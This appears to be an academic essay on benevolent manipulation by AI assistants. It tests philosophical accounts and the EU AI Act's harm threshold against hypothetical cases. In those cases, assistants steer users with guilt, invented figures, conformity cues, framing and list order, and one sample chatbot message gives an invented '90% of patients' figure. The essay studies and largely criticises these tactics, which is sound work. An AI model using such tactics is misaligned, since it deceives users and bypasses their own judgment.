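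In THE COACH, the runner wanted to be fit by spring, but whether to run on a particular evening was up to him. The assistant acted as if that was already settled. But a friend who honestly argues for the run also wants him to reach his goal and hopes to persuade him, so wanting someone to reach his goal can't be enough to impose an end on him. The difference is more likely that the friend relies on the runner seeing the reasons, and would drop the matter if he considered them and stayed at home. So Renzo's answer still depends on an account of which methods leave people free to decide.

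Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, agrees that manipulating people means treating them as if they were machines, but denies that this has to be disrespectful. One of his points is that politeness and the protection of privacy often require manipulation. For example, a host who notices that a guest is tired may yawn and mention an early start, so that the guest can leave without having to ask. This small pretence seems considerate. But it does little to defend the assistant in THE SURGEON, because the host helps the guest do what the guest already wants, while the patient had not yet decided.

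It is also unclear who disrespects the user when the manipulator is software. Manne thinks manipulative acts share an attitude, roughly that of seeing other people as one's playthings. She accepts that an act is manipulative only if the person doing it is manipulative, at least at that moment. An AI assistant may not have attitudes. If it doesn't, it must be the designers who disrespect the user, and designers who never thought about how their system influences people are more negligent than scheming.

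### Infringing some other right

Sophie Gibert (2023) holds that nothing about manipulation as such makes it wrong. Her thesis is that manipulation is wrong if and only if, and because, it influences someone's practical reasoning, without providing additional reasons, in a way that infringes at least one of their other rights against interference (quoted in Parmer's unpublished 2024 reply, *Manipulation in Work and Play*).

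Gibert's argument relies on examples in which someone makes another person reason worse without doing much harm:

- A saleswoman shows a customer expensive suits first, so that he will pay more for a sweater afterwards.
- A lawyer wins over a jury with an expert witness who is charismatic and a family man.
- A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, and he starts taking bad risks.

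Gibert thinks that none of these people does anything wrong, even in one respect. If she is right, making someone's reasoning worse is not wrong in itself, so when manipulation is wrong, something else must make it wrong. In a negotiation, for instance, she thinks it is acceptable to play on the other person's ego, but not to bring up sensitive information to shame him.

THE MENU resembles the saleswoman case. The remark about other customers is true, and it isn't obvious that it infringes any right. So on Gibert's view it is not wrong to exploit a bias in this way, and it would not be wrong even if the remark promoted a dish that was slightly worse for her. THE SURGEON is different if patients have a right to a balanced explanation before they consent. In THE COACH, the false claim that people who give up always regret it may infringe a right not to be misled.

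Gibert herself relies on such a right. In her example, Molly wants to date Tom, who is not tall. She tells him truthfully that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men, so that he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert says this wrongs Tom because he has a right not to be misled. Parmer objects that this is ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of which rights against interference people have. It would also be strange if people had a right not to be misled but no right not to be manipulated. Parmer also thinks Gibert has to explain why people so often complain of manipulation itself if it is never what wrongs them.

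Parmer gives two replies to the examples. First, people do object to many such tactics. Referees penalise some forms of gamesmanship, and lawyers disagree about how far to go for a client. Second, these activities have their own conventions. Knocking someone out is normally wrong but permissible in boxing, because both boxers have agreed to fight. Similarly, players and negotiators may give up their claim not to be manipulated for as long as the game or negotiation lasts.

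This second reply matters for AI assistants because someone who asks an assistant for help has not entered a contest with it. Even if competitive conventions excuse the saleswoman, they don't excuse a system that presents itself as being on the user's side. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. By that standard, the same remark about the fish might be acceptable from a waiter, who everyone knows works for the restaurant, but wrong from an assistant that claims to work for the customer.

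Gibert's view could also directly imply that helpful manipulation is wrong if people had a right that it infringed. Jonathan Parry proposes such a right in *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026). He argues that competent people have a right to control how others may use their good, much as they control how others may use their bodies or property. If so, the assistant in THE MENU may have wronged the user simply by promoting her health without her permission. The runner in THE COACH has a weaker complaint, because he asked for help with his fitness.

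### Is a lucky mistake bad?

On Noggle's 2025 account, manipulation is bad because the mistakes it induces are bad. This is plausible for Paul, the diabetic user who ordered the cake because of the remark about other customers. It is harder to apply to Helen, who was already making a mistake before the remark because she gave later drawbacks half the weight they deserved. The remark added a second mistake that partly cancelled the first, so she ordered what she would have ordered if she had made neither.

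If a mistake is bad only because of its consequences, Helen's second mistake was not bad, and Noggle's account gives the same result as the harm view. But a mistake may be bad in itself, just as a sum is badly done even if two errors cancel and the answer is right. In that case, the assistant did something bad to Helen, but apparently nothing worse than the small mistakes she makes on her own every day.

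Cohen doubts that mistakes are bad in the right way to explain what is wrong with manipulation. Another worry is that people often experience manipulation as a violation, whereas someone who misreads a menu may feel foolish but doesn't feel violated. Noggle could reply that causing another person's mistake is worse than making one's own. That is probably true, but then part of the wrong is in what one person does to another, which an account based only on mistakes does not explain.

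### Help that the person did not want

Manne's argument is about the film *Amélie*, whose heroine secretly arranges events to make other people happy. She engineers a love affair and convinces a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to come back before he died. Manne finds this creepy, although Amélie means well and most of the results are pleasant.

Manne questions whether the manipulation made anyone better off, whereas other critics say that a person can have a complaint without being worse off. Her argument depends on what she calls the veto power view of well-being, which holds that possible goods such as love, knowledge and pleasure are good for you only if you are willing to have them. Willingness is necessary but not sufficient, so the view avoids the implausible result that a person who wants to be miserable benefits from misery. You can also be unwilling to receive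 something in a particular way. A man who is looking for love may not want his friends to seat him next to a potential partner at a dinner party. If he doesn't, Manne thinks they can't help him by doing it.

Manne compares this with a case of a benefit that someone had no right to give. Frank gives Jane a pair of sapphire earrings, which she loves, but he stole them. Frank wronged the earrings' owner, but Jane only benefited. If manipulation broke a general moral rule but helped the target, the target would be in Jane's position and would have no complaint of her own. Manne thinks the people Amélie manipulated do have a complaint of their own, so they can't be in Jane's position.

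If Manne is right, almost no manipulation is benevolent, because manipulators may aim to benefit people but almost never succeed. She allows exceptions for emergencies such as severe depression. She also allows surprise parties, because the organiser can reasonably presume that the guest of honour would welcome one.

The veto power view gives an implausible result in THE SURGEON. Suppose the patient would have objected to the wording but lives ten years longer because of it. The view implies that those years did him no good, which is hard to believe. Manne could reply that the patient was willing to accept the extra years but not the method. But then the manipulation did benefit him, and we have to weigh that benefit against what was wrong with the method, which her argument was supposed to avoid.

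The argument also has a gap, because an unwanted good that does nothing for the target leaves her no worse off. To explain why she can complain, Manne adds that interference often does positive harm, by stopping people from doing what they correctly judged to be best for them, or by hurting and angering them when they find out. But the user of THE MENU may never find out. Manne's remaining objection to cases like hers is that manipulativeness is a vice even when it is harmless, and this does not depend on the veto power view.

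### Manipulation as part of ordinary life

All these arguments assume that something about manipulation needs justifying. Shlomo Cohen gives two arguments against this assumption in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*.

Cohen first argues that manipulation is not pro tanto wrong. If it were, every case would share some feature that makes acts wrong. Cohen considers candidates such as deception, exploitation and disrespect for autonomy, and argues that each is absent from some cases.

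His second argument is that manipulation is not pro tanto bad either. It helps people cooperate, overcome psychological barriers and understand one another when rational persuasion would be useless or make things worse. He thinks something so pervasive and indispensable to a good life can't plausibly be inherently bad. In his view, it seems bad only because people think of extreme examples.

In *An Elusive Concept*, the first chapter of his 2025 book, Cohen describes an ordinary morning to show how common manipulation is. You set your alarm clock ten minutes fast to get yourself out of bed. Your daughter won't take off her pyjamas, so you tell her that if she can dress faster than you, she is really grown up. You are late for a meeting with a sensitive colleague, so you make the delay sound more dramatic than it was. On the stairs you give your grouchy landlord a big smile. It would be strange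 to call each of these a small wrong that you had to justify, and a life without them would probably be colder and harder.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, also starts from everyday life but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks that a large portion of the wrongs people commonly do each other, especially to friends and loved ones, are forms of manipulation. The two philosophers may have different acts in mind, since manipulation seems harmless in the landlord's case but not when a mother uses guilt to control her adult son.

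Cohen's first argument depends on which acts count as manipulation. If smiling at the landlord counts, it is easy to find manipulation with no wrong-making feature, but if it doesn't, Cohen needs other examples. The argument also works only if he has considered every relevant feature. Disregard, for instance, could be a wrong-making feature, and on Klenk's definition it is present in every case of manipulation.

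His second argument is harder to answer, but there can still be a reason against each use of an indispensable practice. Surgery is indispensable, yet there is still a reason not to cut a person open, which is why surgeons avoid it when a pill will do. Cohen could reply that nobody regrets the smile on the stairs in this way, and he seems to be right about the smile.

Whether Cohen's argument extends to AI assistants depends on whether they use manipulation for the purposes he describes. An assistant that praises a nervous beginner a little too warmly before correcting her is easing a difficult moment. The assistant in THE MENU has no awkwardness to smooth over, and it could have just said that the fish is lighter. In THE SURGEON, rational persuasion was available and might well have worked. THE COACH comes closest to Cohen's examples, because the runner already knows the reasons for going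 and they aren't motivating him. If he had asked the assistant to make him feel guilty, it would be rather like the alarm clock that is ten minutes fast. But guilt he didn't ask for may create more friction than it removes.

### Two equally good kettles

In THE EQUAL OPTIONS, the assistant's influence makes no difference to the buyer's welfare, so no benefit could excuse the assistant. The case therefore shows what is objectionable about such influence under each account.

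Several accounts imply that the assistant did nothing wrong. The buyer lost nothing, so she was not harmed. Both kettles suited her equally well, so it is hard to say she made a mistake. On Gibert's view, she has no complaint unless the assistant infringed another right, for example by hiding that the seller earns more on the first kettle. The right Parry describes concerns how others use a person's good, and the assistant was not using hers. Cohen would see nothing wrong with the list order, which may even have spared her a tedious decision.

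Under the argument from autonomy, she has at most a very small complaint. The choice was hers to make, but it couldn't express a preference between the kettles because she had none, and a random list would have influenced her just as much.

Mills's objection applies fully, since the assistant used the buyer's habit of taking the first item to steer her choice. Manne's objection to treating people as playthings applies to whoever designed the list, but her argument about unwanted help does not apply, because the buyer received no special benefit that she could have vetoed. Renzo's position is less clear. The assistant used the buyer's choice for an end that was not hers, but he also thinks that manipulators try to make people fall short of their reasons, and the buyer had no reason to prefer either kettle.

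If the order in which an assistant lists two kettles wrongs the buyer, the wrong is probably tiny, though some people will think the complaint too petty to be a moral one and will count this against Mills and Manne. The stakes are higher when the same assistant serves many buyers. Suppose that a million people buy one of the two kettles, that a random order would split them evenly, and that the assistant's order makes it 60 to 40. The assistant has moved 100,000 sales from one manufacturer to the other without leaving any buyer worse off. The manufacturer that lost the sales can complain, but its complaint is about fair competition, and it would have much the same complaint if the assistant had left its kettle off the list.

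## Harm thresholds in law and in AI companies' rules

Even people who think the kettle buyer has a small complaint would hardly want the state to fine anyone over it. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, bans manipulation only when it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

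### The text of the two bans

Article 5(1)(a) protects everyone. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
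3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of "materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. As a result, the person influenced, someone else or a group suffers significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The guidelines explain terms that the Act leaves undefined, but they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Subliminal techniques include images that flash by too quickly to notice, and also misdirection, which draws attention to one thing so that people overlook another. Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases. They need not be hidden, since people may notice an influence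 and still be unable to resist it. No one has to intend the manipulation, because a system can pick up such techniques from its training data. The Commission cites the 2023 survey by Carroll and colleagues on this point.

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that take advantage of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their particular social or economic circumstances. It keeps the requirement of significant harm but drops the clause about impairing an informed decision, because the Commission thinks people in these groups often have a reduced capacity to make one. Over-indebtedness and temporary unemployment may count as vulnerabilities, but loneliness doesn't, because anybody can be lonely.

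The Act's harm condition is stricter than those in definitions of manipulation because the harm must be significant, but looser because the harm can be to someone other than the person manipulated. An assistant that manipulated a man into a choice that was good for him but ruinous for his children could therefore break the law.

The harm clause also limits only what the Act bans, not what counts as manipulation. The Commission discusses manipulative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm, which would make no sense if manipulation required harm. So the Act gives little support to definitions of manipulation that require harm. Its clauses on technique and distortion cover the process, and the harm clause is a separate test of the outcome.

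### What makes harm significant

The Act does not define significant harm. The Commission takes it to mean significant adverse effects on people's physical or psychological health or on their financial and economic interests. An authority should consider how severe the harm is, how it adds up over time, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. Bruises and temporary discomfort are normally not significant, though a lesser harm may count when the victim is a child.

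The guidelines don't include damage to someone's autonomy among the main types of harm, which is a little surprising because the Commission gives protecting autonomy as a main purpose of the ban. The Act's preamble, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, even mentions "nudging" people in a way that "subverts and impairs their autonomy". But if an impaired decision were itself a significant harm, the fourth condition would add nothing to the third, which is the redundancy problem again.

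### The four cases under the Act

None of the four assistants would clearly break Article 5(1)(a). The verdicts below follow the Commission's reading.

| Case | Manipulative or deceptive technique? | Material distortion? | Significant harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| THE MENU | Arguably, since the remark exploits conformity | Probably too slight | No |
| THE SURGEON | Arguably, since the wording exploits a bias | Probably | Unclear if many patients use the system |
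| THE COACH | Probably, since the guilt is excessive and one claim is false | Possibly | Not to a healthy runner |
| THE EQUAL OPTIONS | Doubtful | Probably too slight | Not to the buyer |

Article 5(1)(b) would matter only if the person belonged to a protected group, for example if the runner had a disability that the assistant exploited. It would still require significant harm.

THE COACH is close to one of the Commission's examples, in which a well-being chatbot meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle exploits users' vulnerabilities and gets some of them to exercise without rest or water. If heart attacks or other serious health problems are a reasonably likely result, the system falls under the ban even though its provider meant no harm. A provider that uses guilt to make people run therefore has to consider users with weak hearts. It could comply by detecting these users and not using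 guilt on them, while still using it on everyone else.

THE SURGEON is harder, because the law applies to a system that many patients use, not just to the one patient the operation helped. Suppose 1,000 people faced the choice in the lung cancer experiment of McNeil and colleagues and chose as its participants did. If an assistant gave everyone the survival figures, 750 would choose surgery, compared with 580 if it gave them the figures for deaths. Because of the wording, 170 more people choose surgery, and at a death rate of 10%, 17 of them die during treatment, while nobody dies during radiation. After five years, however, about 58 of the 170 are alive, compared with about 37 if they had all chosen radiation.

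Seventeen deaths would seem to be significant harm, and a provider could foresee them. But the wording also leaves about 20 more people alive after five years. The Commission weighs benefits against harms in one example, but there the harm is temporary discomfort and the same person gets the benefit. It gives no guidance on whether some patients' longer lives can outweigh other patients' early deaths. If they can't, the ban may cover an assistant that steers patients toward the treatment with the better survival rate.

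The impairment clause is easier to apply to this case. According to the Commission, an informed decision requires understanding the risks and benefits of each choice and how the AI system may affect one's behaviour. The patient doesn't know that the wording determined their choice. The Commission also cites a Court of Justice judgment that even accurate information can mislead consumers if its presentation distorts their decision, so it would not be enough to argue that both figures are true.

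In THE EQUAL OPTIONS the buyer loses nothing, but the Act also counts harm to other persons. If the list order moved 100,000 sales from one manufacturer to another, the first would suffer economic harm. It isn't clear whether a company counts as "another person" under the Act. The Commission's examples of harm all concern human beings or groups of them, and an authority would more naturally treat the shift in kettle sales as a matter of competition law.

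### What the Commission says about influence that helps

The clearest official statement on benevolent manipulation is an example in the guidelines, in which a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer users toward a healthier lifestyle and get them to give up habits such as smoking. The Commission says that quitting may cause users unavoidable discomfort and stress, but that the long-term benefits outweigh this. It concludes that the chatbot is not likely to cause significant harm, so the ban doesn't apply.

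This is the same long-run measure of welfare by which Helen was better off with her salad. It works well for smoking because nearly everyone, probably including most smokers, agrees that quitting is good for the smoker. It would be less convincing for a chatbot that used the same techniques to get people to sleep less and work more, or to have children. The Commission adds that the quit-smoking chatbot makes no hidden attempts to influence decisions "beyond promoting healthy habits", which implies that hidden attempts to promote healthy habits are acceptable under this ban.

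The guidelines also describe a company that teaches its staff to recognise phishing by sending them fake phishing emails. Such emails try to trick people into giving away passwords. The AI system may exploit employees' biases without their awareness, but the Commission places this outside the ban too, because the distortion is temporary and serves training.

The Commission also describes an AI system that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language faster. If the system is open about this and users freely agree to it, the Commission says it "is not manipulative" at all. The Commission does not say whether the smokers agreed to subliminal therapy, but their chatbot falls outside the ban either way because it does no harm. Their better health removes a reason for banning the chatbot but does not settle whether it is manipulative.

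*Recital 29* protects lawful medical treatment that follows medical standards, such as explicit consent. The Commission accepts that, on those terms, AI may even use subliminal techniques in psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation. This wouldn't help the assistant in THE SURGEON much, because the patient agreed to the operation but not to the assistant choosing its words to obtain his agreement.

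Lawful persuasion is also outside the ban. The Commission says persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but the system must be open about its objectives, give accurate and relevant information and let people evaluate that information. It adds that manipulation often aims to benefit the manipulator at the person's expense, while persuasion aligns the interests of both. The quit-smoking chatbot fits neither description exactly, because its influence works like manipulation but its aim is the one the Commission associates with persuasion.

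Manipulation that helps people falls outside Article 5's ban because it is unlikely to cause significant harm, though a provider could be wrong about that likelihood. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) correctly points out that one could read the guidelines as permission under Article 5 to manipulate people for their own benefit, but it wrongly says that the provider or deployer must intend to cause significant harm. The Commission says explicitly that intent to harm is not required, so good intentions don't protect a provider whose system is likely to injure people.

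### How "significant harm" got into the Act

Harm was part of the ban from the start. What changed during the negotiations was the kind and the amount of harm, along with the list of techniques:

| Version | Techniques | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, 2021 | Subliminal techniques | Physical or psychological harm, caused or likely |
| Draft wording, spring 2023 | Also purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Significant harm, caused or likely |
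| Final text, 2024 | The same | Significant harm, caused or reasonably likely |

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted amendments to the proposed article, partly in response to critics who had complained that it was unclear and protected people too little. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the amendments extended the ban beyond subliminal techniques and also covered systems that distort behaviour even when that is not their objective. The word "significant" was already in the draft that the law firm Taylor Wessing reproduced that spring in its *AI Act* (2023) sheet.

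One of these changes broadened the ban and the other narrowed it. Dropping the words "physical or psychological" meant that financial harm could count, so the ban could cover a chatbot that talked people out of their savings. Adding "significant" excluded lesser harms. The ban the EU adopted is much narrower than a ban on every manipulative technique that causes any harm.

Leiser (2024) called for more precise definitions, broader protections and stronger safeguards for users' autonomy in Article 5. This objection goes beyond the word "significant". Someone who cares mainly about autonomy would find it odd that the Act prohibits substantial interference with a person's decision only if it also causes, or is likely to cause, harm.

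The European Commission's guidelines give one reason to accept the harm clause in the AI Act's ban on manipulation. Violations of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines, so the Commission says that authorities should interpret the article narrowly. That argument applies to all the bans in the article, and it doesn't show that legislators had to include a harm clause. A second reason is that ordinary advertising often relies on the same biases as manipulation. The preamble says that common and legitimate commercial practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation, which suggests that legislators did not want the ban to cover them, and a harm clause is one way to exclude them.

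EU legislators don't always include a harm threshold. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), by Abreu Advogados, reports that a regulation the EU published in July 2026 adds two prohibitions to Article 5. One of them, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, will apply from 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. An authority enforcing this ban checks for explicit consent and does not have to show that the person became ill or lost money. Supporters of the harm threshold for manipulation could reply that intimate images made without consent are nearly always harmful, so a separate harm test would be pointless. Much more of what people call manipulation is harmless, and people rarely consent explicitly to everyday influence.

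### European rules without the threshold

A manipulative AI system that falls outside Article 5 can still be illegal, because several other European rules apply to AI systems and do not require significant harm.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling, covers practices that can make consumers take a transactional decision (roughly, one about buying something) that they would not otherwise have taken. According to the European Commission, an authority does not have to prove that anybody's behaviour changed. It usually asks how the practice would affect an average consumer, who is assumed to be reasonably well informed and observant. In a 2024 case about an Italian lender, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair even this consumer's decisions.

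Under this directive, the buyer in THE EQUAL OPTIONS might have a case if the seller had secretly paid for first place on the list, even though both kettles are equally good. Without the payment, her case would be weak. The remark in THE MENU is true and familiar from restaurants, so it probably wouldn't mislead an average customer. The directive barely applies to THE COACH, because deciding to go for a run isn't a purchase, but it could apply if the app used the same guilt to make him renew his subscription.

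The Digital Services Act bans "dark patterns", designs that mislead or coerce users into actions they may not want. The Commission treats dark patterns as an example of the techniques in Article 5 of the AI Act, which also applies when significant harm is likely. But the Digital Services Act's ban applies only to online platforms, so a chatbot that doesn't run on one may not be covered.

The strictest rule is in the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which bans subliminal techniques in advertising on television and video services. If a video service ran an advert for nicotine patches with images that flash by too quickly to see, the advert would be illegal even if it led thousands of viewers to stop smoking. Article 5 of the AI Act wouldn't prohibit a therapeutic chatbot from using similar images for the same purpose. So European law already bans one manipulative technique even when it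 benefits people, but only in a narrow field where the technique is easy to describe and advertisers lose little by giving it up.

### Guilt for a stroke patient's own good

Some experts read the AI Act as if it had no harm threshold either. In *Reaching the last mile?*, Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026) analysed a chatbot that would answer the questions of people who have gone home after a stroke, monitor their recovery and motivate them to follow medical advice. The team, which included design researchers, legal scholars and a doctor, listed the choices a designer faces and worked out how each would affect the chatbot's legal status. Four legal scholars independently reviewed the analysis, and the group repeated the process three times until everyone agreed.

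For the motivating messages, they give six principles, each with an acceptable nudge and a manipulative message. The principles are respect for autonomy, transparency, truthfulness, proportionality, care with vulnerabilities and alignment with the user's goals. An acceptable nudge reminds patients of their own goal of walking daily and asks if they want to go now. The manipulative messages include:

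- "If you skip exercises, you are failing your family";
- "90% of patients like you never skip their exercise", where the figure is invented;
- a claim that taking the medication guarantees that the patient will never have another stroke;
- an instruction to do the exercises now, without any explanation.

According to this list's heading, the manipulative messages lead to exclusion under the AI Act. All the messages encourage patients to do something good for them, so they are much like THE COACH.

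The heading overstates the law. Guilt and invented figures probably count as manipulative or deceptive techniques, but a patient who does her hand exercises because of them recovers better, and the Commission's quit-smoking chatbot, which uses subliminal techniques, is legal because its users benefit. An unexplained instruction, which physiotherapists give every day, hardly qualifies as manipulative. Marsfeldt and colleagues mention in their discussion that the ban applies only if significant harm is likely, and they conclude only that manipulative influence *can* make a chatbot illegal.

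Still, the prohibition could apply to an AI system that manipulates stroke survivors to help them recover. More than half of stroke survivors have long-term physical or cognitive problems, so Article 5(1)(b), on vulnerable groups, may apply to them. The Commission accepts lesser harms as significant for such people. Marsfeldt and colleagues also note that stroke survivors have a higher risk of suicide. Telling a depressed patient every morning that he is failing his family may be dangerous even if it gets him to exercise. A patient who believes that her tablets make another stroke impossible may ignore the first signs of one. In these cases the prohibition would apply because the message was likely to injure people, and a provider would have to show that it had looked into this risk before release.

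The invented 90%, by contrast, is false, but if its only effect is that patients do more hand exercises, it is hard to find a significant harm. It may also fall outside the consumer rules, because it doesn't lead patients to buy anything. Medical device developers must provide clinical evidence for riskier products, but a chatbot that offers only general encouragement may not be a medical device. An assistant could therefore invent figures for a patient's own good without clearly breaking any of these rules, though most people would still not want it to.

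### A ban and a company's own rule

The six principles make more sense as rules that a company gives its own chatbot. Read that way, they have no harm threshold and no exception for the patient's good. A message that relies on guilt breaks the principle about vulnerabilities even when it serves the patient's stated goal. The assistant in THE COACH would satisfy the principle about alignment with the user's goals but break those about truthfulness and vulnerabilities. The assistant in THE SURGEON would probably break the transparency principle, because it never explains why it gave one figure and not the other.

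One good reason for a company's rule to be stricter than the law is that mistakes in applying it do less harm. If an authority wrongly classifies a system as manipulative, the company may lose the product and pay millions. If a developer wrongly classifies a sentence as manipulative, the assistant says something else, such as "You planned to run today". Some users may get a blander coach and a few may run less, which is a real loss but a much smaller one. It is therefore reasonable for the company to rule out doubtful cases as well as clear ones.

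The two rules also need different evidence. An authority usually comes in after a complaint, when it can look for injuries or lost money, and it has to convince a court. The developer knows what it rewarded in training, and it can read test conversations and compare different wordings on simulated users, so it can study how the influence works without waiting for harm. Google DeepMind's researchers did something like this when they counted guilt appeals and false promises in conversations that harmed nobody.

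A third reason is that a rule allowing manipulation for the user's good would require the assistant to predict what is good for each user. Suppose it judges correctly 95% of the time and manipulates people only when it expects to help them. In a million such conversations, it would push 50,000 people the wrong way, as the remark about the cake pushed Paul. Users can't correct these errors if they don't notice the influence, whereas they can argue with a bad explanation.

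Small harms also matter more to a company than to a court applying Article 5. The European Commission says that the effects on individuals must be significant in each case, though the number of people affected also matters. An assistant that tricked ten million users into each spending €2 more than they wanted would cost them €20 million, yet the ban might not apply. The other European rules would cover some such cases, but a company that wants its users to trust it has reason to forbid all of them.

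A company's rule can still have exceptions. A user may ask for pressure, as the runner did in one version of THE COACH, or may want to practise resisting a manipulative salesman. A rule can allow this based on the user's informed request, much as the Commission does with the language learner, without asking the assistant to decide whether the result will be good. Emergencies are harder. If someone is about to kill himself and an exaggerated appeal to his family would stop him, a flat rule against using guilt forbids the appeal. A developer might accept that loss because an assistant allowed to manipulate people in emergencies will sometimes see an emergency where there isn't one. Others would think that saving a life matters more than keeping the rule consistent.

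Any affected person can complain to an authority about a breach of the ban in Article 5, but a developer normally decides for itself whether its chatbot has broken the company's own rule and what to do about it. The developer can also rewrite the rule if following it drives away too many subscribers.

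## Should definitions of AI manipulation drop the harm condition?

A company can forbid its chatbot to manipulate people for their own good even though the law allows it. Whether the *definition* of manipulation should mention harm is a separate question. The argument for leaving harm out has three premises:

1. Some influence that helps a person, or leaves them no worse off, is manipulation.
2. A definition meant for detecting manipulation should cover all of it.
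3. A definition with a harm condition does not cover manipulation that helps or does no harm.

A definition meant for detecting manipulation should therefore not have a harm condition. This argument does not settle whether definitions for other purposes, such as deciding whom to fine, should have one.

### The nurse and the heart patient

Barnhill tried out a harm condition and gave it up in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, an early draft of the account with the self-interest clause. In one example, an adviser gets a president to approve torture and an invasion by telling him that looking tough will win him re-election. The president is far too self-interested, so his desires and emotions fall short of the ideals, but Barnhill doesn't think the adviser manipulates him. One explanation is that the president is acting in his own interest, so Barnhill considered adding the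 condition that manipulated people do not act in their best interests.

Barnhill then applied this addition to a man who stubbornly refuses his heart medicine. A nurse says flirtatiously, "You're not going to make me beg, are you?" He smiles and takes it. Barnhill thinks the nurse manipulates him even though the medicine is good for him, so she rejected the addition and settled on the weaker clause about what is typically, or probably, against a person's interests.

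Someone could object that the nurse is only being charming. Barnhill's verdict is an intuition, and she also thinks that asking for a date in a cute, flirtatious way is not necessarily manipulation. A reader who takes the nurse's remark as ordinary warmth may take the remark about the fish in THE MENU the same way.

But the premise needs only one example, and the nurse's tactic can be made less charming. Suppose she tells the patient that his daughter will never forgive him if he dies, which she has no reason to believe, and he takes the tablets out of guilt. Most people would probably call that manipulation. Now suppose the pharmacy discovers a week later that it mixed up the bottles, and the tablets have made him ill. Hardly anyone would think the mix-up affects whether the nurse manipulated him.

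### Do we need to detect harmless manipulation?

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, distinguishes two standards for choosing a definition of manipulation. On the narrow standard, a good definition covers all cases of manipulation and nothing else. On the broad standard, the practical and moral effects of using the definition also matter, though Klenk leaves open how much. The premise about detection is nearly trivial on the narrow standard but open to dispute on the broad one.

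People mostly want to detect manipulation because of the harm it does, and they may stop using a test that flags every harmless nudge. Klenk similarly objects that the broad definition Kenton and colleagues adopted for safety reasons covers so much that it can obscure what manipulation is and burden designers with too many requirements.

The comparison with toast is misleading in one respect, because a helpful guilt trip uses the same tactic as a harmful one, whereas toast is not a small fire. Suppose a developer tests a fitness coach that exaggerates guilt on 1,000 users, and all of them get fitter. Under a harm condition, the developer can truthfully report that the coach manipulated nobody. The developer then releases the coach to the public, including some people with eating disorders. Readers of the report would have had no warning, although the developer had seen the coach use the tactic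 on all 1,000 test users.

### Harm by another name

A defender of the harm condition can also broaden what counts as harm so that the condition includes the helpful cases. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025), a benchmark that sorts manipulative AI behaviour by type of harm, does this. Its types include physical, economic, emotional and psychological harm, and also "autonomy harm", which covers deception, coercive persuasion and misleading framing. THE SURGEON might count as autonomy harm even though the patient lives longer. But then the case meets the harm condition only because of the autonomy category, and the other types of harm add nothing, which is the redundancy problem.

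Another way is to require an unequal result instead of a bad one. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) defines manipulation by AI as influence that someone intentionally designs to bypass a person's reasoning and to create an "asymmetry of outcomes" between the person and whoever uses the AI. This phrase has at least three readings:

- The two sides come out unequally. Then THE EQUAL OPTIONS meets the condition if the seller earns more on the first kettle. But THE MENU also meets it if the user gains more than the restaurant, which can hardly be the point.
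- The influencer gains more than the person. Then THE COACH depends on whether a subscription is worth more to the company than a spring of running is to the user.
- The influencer gains at the person's expense. This is a harm condition again, and none of the four cases meets it.

Only the second reading is a real alternative to a harm condition. It fits the case of sellers fairly well, but someone would still have to measure both sides' gains before classifying a false claim about missed runs as manipulation.

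### The mathematics tutor

The main worry about dropping the harm condition is that "manipulation" could then include ordinary teaching. Carroll and colleagues describe software that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises. Its makers want it to change what pupils believe about mathematics, and it would be useless if it didn't. Evans and Kasirzadeh are among the researchers who classify all intentional influence as manipulative, and by that standard the software manipulates a pupil whenever it teaches her something. If "manipulation" applies equally to a lesson on fractions and a con trick, people can no longer use the word as a warning.

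A harm condition would exclude the lesson, but it would also exclude too many other cases. Suppose the tutor gives a pupil three easy fractions before a hard one, because this will help her understand the hard one. The next day she wants to stop, and the tutor makes up a claim that everyone else in her class has already finished. She does ten more exercises and learns more. She benefits on both days, so a harm condition would not count either day as manipulation. A process condition distinguishes the two days, because on the second day the tutor used a false claim to keep her working.

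A definition with a harm condition but no process condition also covers too much. If the tutor's honest but muddled explanation leaves the pupil more confused, it harms her, but nobody would call it manipulation. The tutor example is therefore a good argument for requiring something beyond intentional influence, but it gives little support for requiring harm.

Process conditions can be too broad as well. Klenk, who defines manipulation by indifference to whether people see their reasons, warns that generative AI systems may count as manipulative whatever they do. Software that keeps whichever order of exercises raises test scores also takes no account of whether pupils see reasons. On a reading Klenk allows, a method's function determines whether it is manipulative, which may solve the problem. Showing pupils reasons is part of how the order works if it raises scores by helping them follow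 each step, but not if it does so by making them anxious about their classmates. The developer would have to find out which is happening, and couldn't tell from test scores alone.

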